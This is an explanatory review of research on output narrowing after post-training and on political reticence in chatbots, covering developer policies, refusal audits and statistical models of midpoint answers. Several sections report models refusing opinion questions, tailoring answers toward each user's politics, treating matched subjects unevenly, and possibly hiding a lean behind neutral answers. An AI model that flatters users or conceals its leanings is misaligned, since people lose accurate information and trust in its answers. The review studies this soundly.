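In experiments published in July 2026, Jang and colleagues tested whether tuned models can vary their answers when they ought to. One experiment, which closely resembles a repeated opinion poll, used 20 questions with five-point scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. GPT-4o answered each question in the role of five different people, 50 times per role, at a temperature of 1. In 57 of the 100 combinations of question and role, it gave the same answer all 50 times. In 80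 of them, one answer made up more than 90 percent of the runs.

Those figures do not show where on the scale the answers fell, but GPT-4o did favor the middle in a simpler task. Jang and colleagues asked it to pick a digit from 1 to 5, giving each an equal chance, and it picked 3 in about 94 percent of 200 calls.

This request has no subject to be neutral about and no side to avoid, yet the result looks just like a fixed neutral answer on a five-point scale. When the range was 1 to 10, GPT-4o picked 7 in 97 percent of calls, so it favours particular numbers rather than the centre as such. An opinion question gives a model far more information than a request for a random digit, so this preference probably matters most when nothing else distinguishes the options, as in the nearly flat row of the table above.

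When the researchers asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. It evidently used the percentages to identify the more likely answer, then gave that answer every time.

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on five such tasks to find out whether post-training was responsible. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual proportions. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

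The average distance from the target rose after post-training from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The Mistral model is the most informative because its public description mentions supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers, but no RLHF. Its answers still moved further from the target than those of the Llama model, which did go through RLHF. All three base models failed the two tasks that asked for an uneven spread over five options.

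One weakness of this comparison is that the base models saw three worked examples before each question, while the tuned models received the question alone in their usual chat format. A further experiment used the same prompt throughout. The researchers took the change that tuning had made to a model's weights and added it to the base model in stages. For Qwen 2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and reached 0.52 with 125 percent of it. The average probability of the most likely answer rose from 59 to 95 percent.

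This effect comes from training a model to respond to requests, not from additional training in general. Qwen 2.5 Coder starts from the same base model and adds trillions of tokens of text prediction, without teaching the model to follow instructions. Its average distance was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20.

Tuned models can still give a fairly accurate description of the distribution they fail to produce. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one answer per call. Some described the model's bias, included examples, or gave a method for drawing at random. The average distance from the target distribution never fell below 0.43. Two other prompts asked for the whole distribution at once, either as a list of 20 answers or as a set of probabilities, and the distance dropped to 0.03. Similarly, on 100 Pew questions, a single description of how Americans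 would answer had a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated people.

A model that always answers 3 may therefore still be able to describe how people disagree. That description doesn't show which way the model itself leans, just as stating accurately how a country divides on immigration doesn't reveal which side the speaker is on.

GPT-4o, the main model in these experiments, dates from 2024, and a smaller set of tests on later models gave mixed results. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11 percent of calls. When asked for a digit from 1 to 5 with equal chances, Claude gave the same digit every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common digit 46 percent of the time. All the later models could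 describe the distributions almost perfectly. Post-training evidently does not have to cause severe narrowing, but the comparison cannot show what OpenAI did differently.

### Sameness in concepts and across models

Narrowing also affects the associations models make between ideas. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, developers had fine-tuned both models on examples but preference-tuned only one, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of preference tuning.

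In one task, 150 simulated people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. The researchers tested whether different simulated people held different associations or only varied at random around a shared one. Real people scored 15.8 on the study's measure of how much individuals differ. Every model scored lower, and the preference-tuned models generally scored about the same as their counterparts or lower. The Gemma pair was an exception when the researchers varied the temperature.

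The other task asked which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People's concepts of politicians varied more than their concepts of animals. The estimated probability that a population holds more than one concept was 69 percent for politicians and 43 percent for animals. The models showed no such increase for politicians. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may target political concepts more heavily during preference tuning. If so, the narrowing would be partly specific to contested subjects. The study did not test this, and its models are small and old.

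Different models also resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as requests for ideas. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers gave strikingly similar responses. The models may share training text, or one may have learned from another's output. Five chatbots choosing the midpoint on a question about gun control is therefore weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be. Models still differ in some habits, though, and in the random-number tests by Jang and colleagues, six models had five different favourite numbers between them.

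### Which stage is responsible

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference tuning. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Earlier studies attributed the loss of diversity in models' answers to different stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites one study that found the steepest loss in storytelling during direct preference optimization (DPO), a preference-tuning method. It cites another that attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and a third that attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning.

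A few developers publish a copy of their model after every stage, which lets researchers compare the stages directly. The table combines three studies of such models. A rising number in the top row means worse performance, while falling numbers in the other rows mean less variety.

| Model and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
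| OLMo-2: distance from the requested proportions (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Tulu 3: diversity of poems (Zhang and colleagues) | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | – |
| Olmo 3 Think: diversity over 15 tasks, relative to base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct: the same measure (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning and DPO narrow the model's answers by about the same amount, and reinforcement learning then narrows them a little further. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so the figures show how much narrowing each stage added, not how much each method would cause on its own.

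The Tulu 3 figures count against typicality bias as the main explanation. The bias works through raters' preferences, but the model had lost more than half of its diversity before preference tuning began. DPO then halved what was left. Typicality bias may account for much of this second drop, but the first needs another cause.

The most likely cause is the choice of examples. The most useful evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The two versions of Olmo 3 in the table went through the same kinds of training, but on different data. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million examples that came from only two other models. It lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity at that stage, and DPO had little left to remove. The developers made the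 Instruct version by training the fine-tuned Think model further on examples from a wider range of sources. Some of the lost diversity returned, and DPO then removed much of it again.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its training examples, including how much they vary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can increase or reduce the diversity of a model's answers, depending on the model and the data. This may explain why some studies find that it doesn't narrow them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by a researcher named Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the answers to between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all meant the same thing for a given question.

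Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks narrows a model's answers less than its reputation suggests. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that skipped the other two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity. Rewards for correct mathematics or code put little direct pressure on how a model summarises an article or writes a story, so diversity can survive there even without a KL penalty, although the earlier formula might seem to predict total collapse. Diversity fell sharply where the reward favoured one way of answering. In the Instruct version, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems.

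Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 38 percent of the loss remained on one programming test and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. Opinion questions can't be checked this way because they have no correct answers.

On prompts about values and contested topics, the Think version lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity, more than its average over all tasks. But a separate program that compared responses in pairs found that they still contradicted each other fairly often, so similar wording did not always mean the same position. The Instruct version's responses contradicted each other less often, which suggests that its positions had converged along with its wording. The measurements cannot show whether the contradictions came from a real range of views or from incoherence.

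Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning together cause most of the narrowing. Supervised fine-tuning often causes the larger loss of diversity, but the amount depends on how varied the examples are. Preference tuning narrows answers more consistently, because its objective rewards the best single answer and does not reward variety across runs. Even so, DPO slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and programming tasks where supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of it. Outsiders cannot determine how much each stage contributes in the leading commercial models, because they have no matching base model to compare with the finished one.

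## Are models trained to avoid taking sides, and is that evasion?

Narrowing makes a model repeat its most likely answer, but something else has to make the middle answer the most likely one. Training a model not to take sides would have that effect, and two of the largest developers have published accounts of their methods that show they train for this.

### What developers train for

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the most explicit about this training. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards responses for being close to a set of written traits. Anthropic has used such traits since early 2024. Under one of them, Claude should inform people or discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". The reason given, in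 the first person, is that "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion".

A stricter trait is that Claude should answer so that people could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A model can follow the first trait openly, by telling the user that it would rather not give its view. The second depends on what an observer can infer, so a model without a lean could satisfy it by answering naturally, while a model with a strong lean would have to hide its lean. On a political questionnaire, the easiest way for either model to comply is to choose the midpoint every time.

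Under the formula for preference tuning, a small reward would be enough to do this. Suppose the polarised model, which gives the midpoint only 10 percent of the time, is trained with a reward half a point higher for the midpoint than for every other answer, and β is 0.1. The odds of the midpoint then rise by a factor of about 148, which takes its share from 10 to 94 percent. This illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for Claude, because Anthropic's post gives neither the reward difference nor β and describes training on conversations, not questionnaires.

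Anthropic also gives Claude a system prompt on its own website, a set of instructions given to the model before each conversation. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to present several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic found that the system prompt can make a substantial difference. Companies that build on Claude through the API do not have to follow these standards, so a survey run through the API may measure the effect of training without that of the prompt. Anthropic kept the same policy in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, where it describes the policy as professional reticence.

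OpenAI's approach is visible in how it scores its models. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. Another model grades each response from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
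- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- declining a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI's bias evaluation penalizes both personal opinions and unjustified refusals, so a model scores best when it engages with the question without giving its own opinion. OpenAI built the evaluation for training as well as testing. It gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias scores by about 30 percent. When bias appeared, personal opinions were among the most common forms, and refusals were rare.

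The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, sets out the same policy. In an earlier announcement about the Spec, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". The December 2025 version covered politics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and support for human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar overall, in both philosophy and practice.

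Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules, and the best scores were 84 percent for an Anthropic model and 79 percent for an OpenAI one. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions and less well at avoiding political manipulation.

### Pressure from governments

In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors. According to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), developers responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. When Anthropic published its post that November, Fortune (2025) covered it in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

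Federal policy cannot have started this training, since Anthropic's traits go back to early 2024, but it gives developers another reason to continue, because they could now lose government business if their models visibly lean to one side. The government has less power over what companies offer the public. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that American companies have free speech rights, so direct restrictions on how they moderate speech may be unconstitutional.

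Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that Chinese rules require generated text to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit material that endangers national unity. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, deals with transparency and systemic risk. A Chinese model and an American one might therefore give the same noncommittal answer for different reasons.

### How often models decline

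Published refusal rates range from almost zero to 100 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

Anthropic's evaluation produced some of the lowest refusal rates. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair makes the same request from opposite political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9 percent. Hedging was more common, with Opus 4.1 acknowledging opposing views in 46 percent of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. On even-handedness, meaning equally helpful treatment of both requests, Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (97) and Grok 4 (96) and ahead of GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66).

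Most of these prompts ask for a piece of work, such as a persuasive essay, a story or a review of the evidence. A model can write these for both sides without giving its own view, so it can have a low refusal rate on this test even if it never shares its opinions.

The graders also disagreed about empty answers, so a bland answer can pass or fail a neutrality test depending on the grader. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which a response only acknowledged that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. GPT-5 sometimes graded pairs containing such a response as even-handed, but Claude did not.

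### The September 2026 audit

Timoneda asked models directly for their opinions and counted any answer that didn't give one as a refusal. This included answers that deflected the question, disclaimed any personal views, or described both sides without endorsing either. On abortion, five of the six systems in the audit refused at least three-quarters of the time by this standard.

The audit consisted of 7,500 scripted conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. In most conversations, the simulated user revealed a randomly assigned view over seven turns of small talk, then asked the question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other conversations opened with the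 question, which showed how each system answers a user it knows nothing about. Timoneda ran every combination of system, topic and user 50 times at the developers' default settings.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each classified every answer and scored those that took a position. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The two models agreed in 93.9 percent of cases, and their scores correlated at 0.74 with those of a human coder who checked 700 answers. Both were also among the models audited, but the main results held when Timoneda used either one alone as the judge.

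Timoneda left refusals unscored instead of giving them a 5, because declining to choose between two sides "is not the same as holding a moderate view". A system can average 5 by refusing everyone, by giving everyone a balanced verdict, or by telling liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. Counting refusals as 5 puts several of the six systems within a few tenths of the midpoint on abortion, even though they treat users quite differently.

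| System | Refused a stranger | Refused overall | Shift towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | – |

The last column covers only answers that took a position. It shows how many points these answers moved towards the user's side for each step on a five-step range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

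GPT-5.5 was the only system that usually gave an opinion. Its average was 6.79 for strangers, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. Its answers for strong conservatives were a mixture of liberal, neutral and conservative ones, which averaged out close to neutral.

All 900 of Gemma's answers were refusals. Claude refused every stranger but took a position in 48 of 139 answers (35 percent) to strong conservatives, compared with about 3 percent for everyone else. Some of those 48 answers were liberal and some conservative, so Claude was not simply agreeing with the user. DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral seldom took a position, and when they did, it depended on who was asking. The figures for these three rest on few answers. When Timoneda assigned every refused answer the value that would most weaken the pattern, the only abortion result that held was GPT-5.5's.

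The systems did not avoid every political question. All six condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser. On climate change, four of them stayed with the scientific consensus whatever the user believed. Gemma avoided answering sceptics about half the time, and Grok's average score fell from 9.64 out of 10 for strangers to 6.78 for strong sceptics. Reticence also varied among contested subjects. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96 percent of the time regardless of the user, while DeepSeek answered most people and tended to agree with them.

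All six systems moved towards the user's taste in pizza, and Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability. The evidence for this is strong for Claude and Grok, which almost always told a stranger what they thought of pineapple on pizza but almost never what they thought of abortion. It is weaker for Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral, which refused a stranger's question about pizza in 89 to 97 percent of conversations, although the judges often disagreed about those answers. These three may generally disclaim preferences, which would produce neutral answers on politics without any rule about politics.

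An overall average can hide a change in how a model answers, as two Grok releases show. Grok 3, tested in February 2026, gave strong liberals answers that averaged 9.2 on abortion when it took a position at all. By July, Grok 4.3 gave them scores between 3.9 and 4.7. Yet with refusals counted as 5, the two releases had similar overall averages, 5.10 and 4.72.

### The August 2026 press test

A month before the audit appeared, the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 presented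 both sides in 57 percent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 43 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

Even the chatbots marketed as alternatives to left-leaning AI gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the conservative platform Gab describes as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers, and Grok 4.3 did so in 40 percent.

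GPT-5.5 readily took sides in both the press test and the audit. The results for Claude seem to conflict. In the audit, it refused to take a position on abortion in 92 percent of its answers, but it argued for only one side on 43 percent of the Post's questions. The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference. The Post also asked about issues such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and military conquest, where Claude's training to hold back may be weaker than on abortion. As The Decoder points out, some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer is not always biased.

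OpenAI's figures look very different from the Post's. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That estimate predates GPT-5.5 and includes all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so readers can learn little from it about how ChatGPT answers political questions.

### What would count as neutral

All these tests assume some definition of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, because every way of handling a political question relies on some values, such as tolerance, and declining to act tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are a political position too. If they are right, "neither agree nor disagree" is not automatically the neutral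 answer to a survey question.

They do think that developers can approximate neutrality, and describe several ways to do it. The simplest is refusal, which is clear and safe but frustrates users and can keep useful information from them. Avoidance means giving a related response that does not answer the question. For example, a model asked what share of the budget should go to schools might reply that schools teach children aged 5 to 18. The user learns something, but may not notice that the model has dodged the question. Under reasonable pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable viewpoints. This is the most informative option, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak positions may look as credible as strong ones.

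A system can be neutral in each answer but not overall. Fisher and colleagues call a system uniformly neutral if it responds the same way to everyone, and they warn that refusing only one side can bias a system even when each refusal looks harmless. Claude's answers on abortion in the audit are not uniformly neutral, since strong conservatives were far more likely than others to get an opinion. GPT-5.5 is not uniformly neutral either, but it comes closer to what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, in which a system mirrors each user's views, although few people would call that neutral in everyday speech.

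Stray and colleagues let people who disagree with each other determine which response is neutral. Suppose two groups take opposite sides of an issue, and let s₁ and s₂ be their average approval of a response on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers discard any response if another would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. Of the remaining responses, the neutral one has the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂. Equal approval is not enough by itself, because a useless answer that both groups dislike equally would also have no gap.

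They tested the definition on 20 American controversies, using 1,600 AI responses and 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four of the issues and rated one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average approval from each side.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
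| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 with a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 by default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 by default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 by default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The response with a paragraph for each side was the most neutral on 60 percent of the issues. Each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of a response that argued that side's case. Grok's default answers were almost as evenly balanced, but on 19 of the 20 issues, some other response got more approval from one side without losing any from the other.

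These results count against the bland middle answer. People on both sides liked a response that stated each side's arguments, unlike one that says "neither agree nor disagree". The balanced format worked less well on some topics. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percentage points lower for the balanced response than for one that took the conservative side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides".

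Approval is a limited definition because it measures how fair an answer seems to readers, who may approve of something inaccurate. It also applies to one response at a time, so it cannot detect a model that gives fair answers to some users and partisan ones to others.

### Reticence or evasion?

People do not usually call a judge evasive for declining to discuss abortion, or a teacher for not telling a class how to vote. The rule against taking sides is well known, and it exists so that everyone who depends on the judge or teacher can expect fair treatment. Fisher and colleagues mention similar norms in the media, universities and government. They also give moral reasons for neutrality, including respect for people's freedom to decide for themselves.

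The case for neutrality is arguably stronger for a chatbot than for a teacher. A teacher influences a few hundred pupils, while each of the leading chatbots has hundreds of millions of users. Experiments have shown that conversations with AI can change people's political attitudes and which candidates they prefer, so a chatbot that favoured one side could shift opinion on a scale no individual could match. Stray and colleagues add an argument from mediation, where mediators stay neutral to keep the trust of both sides.

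Developers also have self-interested reasons for this reticence. Timoneda notes that anyone can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position, so silence protects the company. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Mixed motives don't make the reticence dishonest, since judges protect their courts' reputation in the same way, but a developer with such motives could be satisfied with a model that only looks neutral.

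The main argument for calling it evasion is that the professional norm covers conduct as well as talk. A judge who never mentions politics but always rules for the same party has broken it. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in AI models by making the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. Asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm. Asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements. The responses treat the two religions differently, even though neither states a political opinion.

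On their measure of whether a model's tone and framing stay the same across such pairs, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5 percent. The scores depend on another model's judgement, and the pairs are not exactly equivalent. For instance, a writer might reasonably take more care with an attack on a minority religion. Still, the low scores suggest that the even-handedness in Anthropic's results depends partly on what a test measures. Gemini presented both sides in nearly all of its answers to the Washington Post, and an earlier version scored 97 percent in Anthropic's evaluation, yet Gemini's tone on matched subjects was often uneven.

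A judge admits to withholding an opinion rather than claiming to have none, which suggests a test for whether a model is being evasive. Anthropic's trait saying that it isn't Claude's "place" to offer an opinion passes this test. A model would fail it by claiming to have no political views when its other answers lean consistently to one side. Timoneda's definition of refusal covers both kinds of statement, so the audit cannot show how common each is.

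A judge also keeps quiet with everyone. Gemma kept quiet with everyone who asked it directly about abortion, and Claude did the same on Catalan independence but not on abortion. An individual user can't tell whether a model is this consistent, because that requires comparing many conversations.

Finally, a system that withholds an opinion should not express it elsewhere. In an exploratory part of the audit, Timoneda scored what the systems wrote about abortion before the user asked the question. By the user's last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. It then declined to take a position about three-quarters of the time. This is inconsistent but poor evidence of a concealed opinion, because a system that agrees with each user has no single view to conceal. Gemma comes closer to the pattern critics have in mind. Its replies to strong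 liberals leaned their way after the first three statements, reaching 7.03, then returned to the middle just before the question, which it always refused to answer.

Declining to give an opinion is therefore evasive only when the model denies a lean that its other work shows, or gives its opinion to some people and withholds it from others. Current systems have a mixed record by that standard. There is stronger evidence that they treat users and subjects unequally than that they hide an opinion behind a neutral answer.

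Training can also target a model's political lean, not just its statements of opinion. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, with a reward that was highest for responses midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that vague or noncommittal answers would receive a low reward. Consistency of tone rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and the average helpfulness score rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. A model can evidently learn to be more balanced without becoming less informative, although another AI model wrote the examples that defined the middle here.

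## Can zero variance by itself tell evasion from neutrality?

Zero variance cannot by itself distinguish evasion from neutrality. A model that gives the midpoint in every run has zero variance whether its developer rewarded that answer, post-training narrowed a range of answers down to it, or the model has no lean. These explanations differ in how the model came to its answer and how it would respond if the question were changed. Two small calculations show how much of that difference identical answers can hide.

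### Different training, same answer

The table shows the percentage of runs that give each answer for the polarised model and for the moderate one, which starts with 40 percent of its answers at the midpoint. Preference tuning rewards the polarised model for neutral answers, and the midpoint's advantage is 5 after division by β. The moderate model gets no such reward, and its answers only narrow, with a γ of 5.

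| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised, before tuning | 36 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| Polarised, after a reward for the midpoint | 2.3 | 0.6 | 94.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Moderate, before tuning | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Moderate, after narrowing | 0.1 | 2.9 | 93.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Both models now give the midpoint about 94 percent of the time. The polarised model has learned to avoid a question it used to take strong positions on, while the moderate model has only become more consistent.

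The few answers other than the midpoint can still help tell the two models apart, but stronger training makes them rarer. In fifty runs, each model would give about three such answers. The polarised model's would mostly be at the ends of the scale, and the moderate model's would nearly all be a 2 or a 4. If training is stronger, with β half as large, the midpoint's share rises to 99.96 percent for the polarised model and 99.6 percent for the moderate one. Fifty runs of either model will then most likely contain only midpoints, so the answers won't show which model produced them.

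Developers can train a model to behave like the polarised one, though its avoidance may be nearly complete on some prompts and only partial on others. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt, five of them with an added instruction to be neutral. It then used DPO to train the model to take no stance, with another model judging the responses. After three rounds, 96 percent of the trained model's responses were neutral on one set of prompts, but only 45 percent were on another.

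A researcher who has the model from before and after preference tuning can do better than count answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the reward implied by DPO as

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

up to a constant, where π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after tuning. Dividing by β leaves the logarithm of how much each answer's probability changed. For the polarised model, this figure is 5 higher for the midpoint than for every other answer. For the moderate model, it is 2.8 higher than for a 2 or a 4 and 5.5 higher than for a 1 or a 5, because narrowing reduces an answer's share more if the answer was rare to begin with.

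This method's estimate is unreliable for answers that the earlier model rarely gave. The method also misses any avoidance taught by supervised fine-tuning examples, because the right model for comparison is the one that entered preference tuning, and that model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already.

Both causes can act on the same model, and they can work against each other. If the polarised model is subject to both the reward and the same narrowing, its midpoint share ends at only 12 percent, because narrowing favours the extreme answers it started with. Bringing the midpoint back to 94 percent would require a reward advantage of nearly 10 instead of 5. A fixed midpoint on a question where the base model was polarised therefore suggests strong pressure towards the middle.

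### A mild lean that looks like neutrality

The second calculation concerns how the scale records a lean. Statisticians often treat an answer on an opinion scale as a rough measurement of a continuous value that nobody can observe directly. As *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains, cutpoints divide the range of this value into sections, and the section the value falls into determines the recorded answer. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies the same approach to ratings of text written by language models.

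Let μ be the model's tendency on a question, with positive values towards agreement, and let σ be the amount of random noise from run to run. With cutpoints τ at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of answer k is

P(k) = Φ((τ_k − μ) / σ) − Φ((τ_{k−1} − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. The midpoint covers values between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is 0.4 and σ is 1, its probability is Φ(0.1) − Φ(−0.9), or 54 percent minus 18 percent, which is 36 percent. The table compares this case with four others and adds a two-option question on which the model agrees whenever the value is above 0.

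| Tendency μ | Noise σ | Midpoint on five points | "Agree" or "strongly agree" on five points | Agrees when there are two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 36% | 46% | 66% |
| 0 | 0.05 | over 99.99% | almost 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 98% | 2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 2% | 98% | over 99.99% |

A model can give a nearly fixed answer without being neutral. With little noise, a model with a mild lean of 0.4 gives the midpoint 98 percent of the time, so on the five-point scale it looks almost the same as a model with no lean. With a slightly stronger lean of 0.6, it almost always answers "agree". A neutral model's answers can also vary, as in the top row, where a model with no lean gives the midpoint in fewer than four runs out of ten.

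Removing the midpoint distorts the results in the other direction. With σ at 1, the model that leans by 0.4 agrees in 66 percent of runs. With σ at 0.05, it agrees in practically all of them, and even a lean of 0.1 would produce 98 percent agreement. A unanimous forced choice therefore shows the direction of a lean but is weak evidence of its strength.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) derives a similar result from how models sample tokens. Sampling from softmax is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each option's score and taking the highest total, with the temperature setting the size of the noise. As the temperature approaches zero, the choice depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

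Some common statistical methods hide the problem by fixing σ at 1. They have to fix something because such a scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out about a similar scale for ability. But on a two-option question, a lean of 0.4 with noise of 0.05 gives the same results as a lean of 8 with noise of 1. If the true noise is 0.05, an analyst who assumes it is 1 will report a lean twenty times too large. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes σ at 1 when it fits preferences to a model's choices between pairs of items. Its "decisiveness" score runs from 0 for complete ambivalence to 1 for a model that always picks the item it ranks higher, so weak but steady preferences can get a high score.

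### How steady real models are

A dispute over GPT-4o fits this pattern. *Utility Engineering* (2025) made models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another, and GPT-4o appeared to value some nationalities above others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a midpoint, "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. When they used a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers again ranked the countries.

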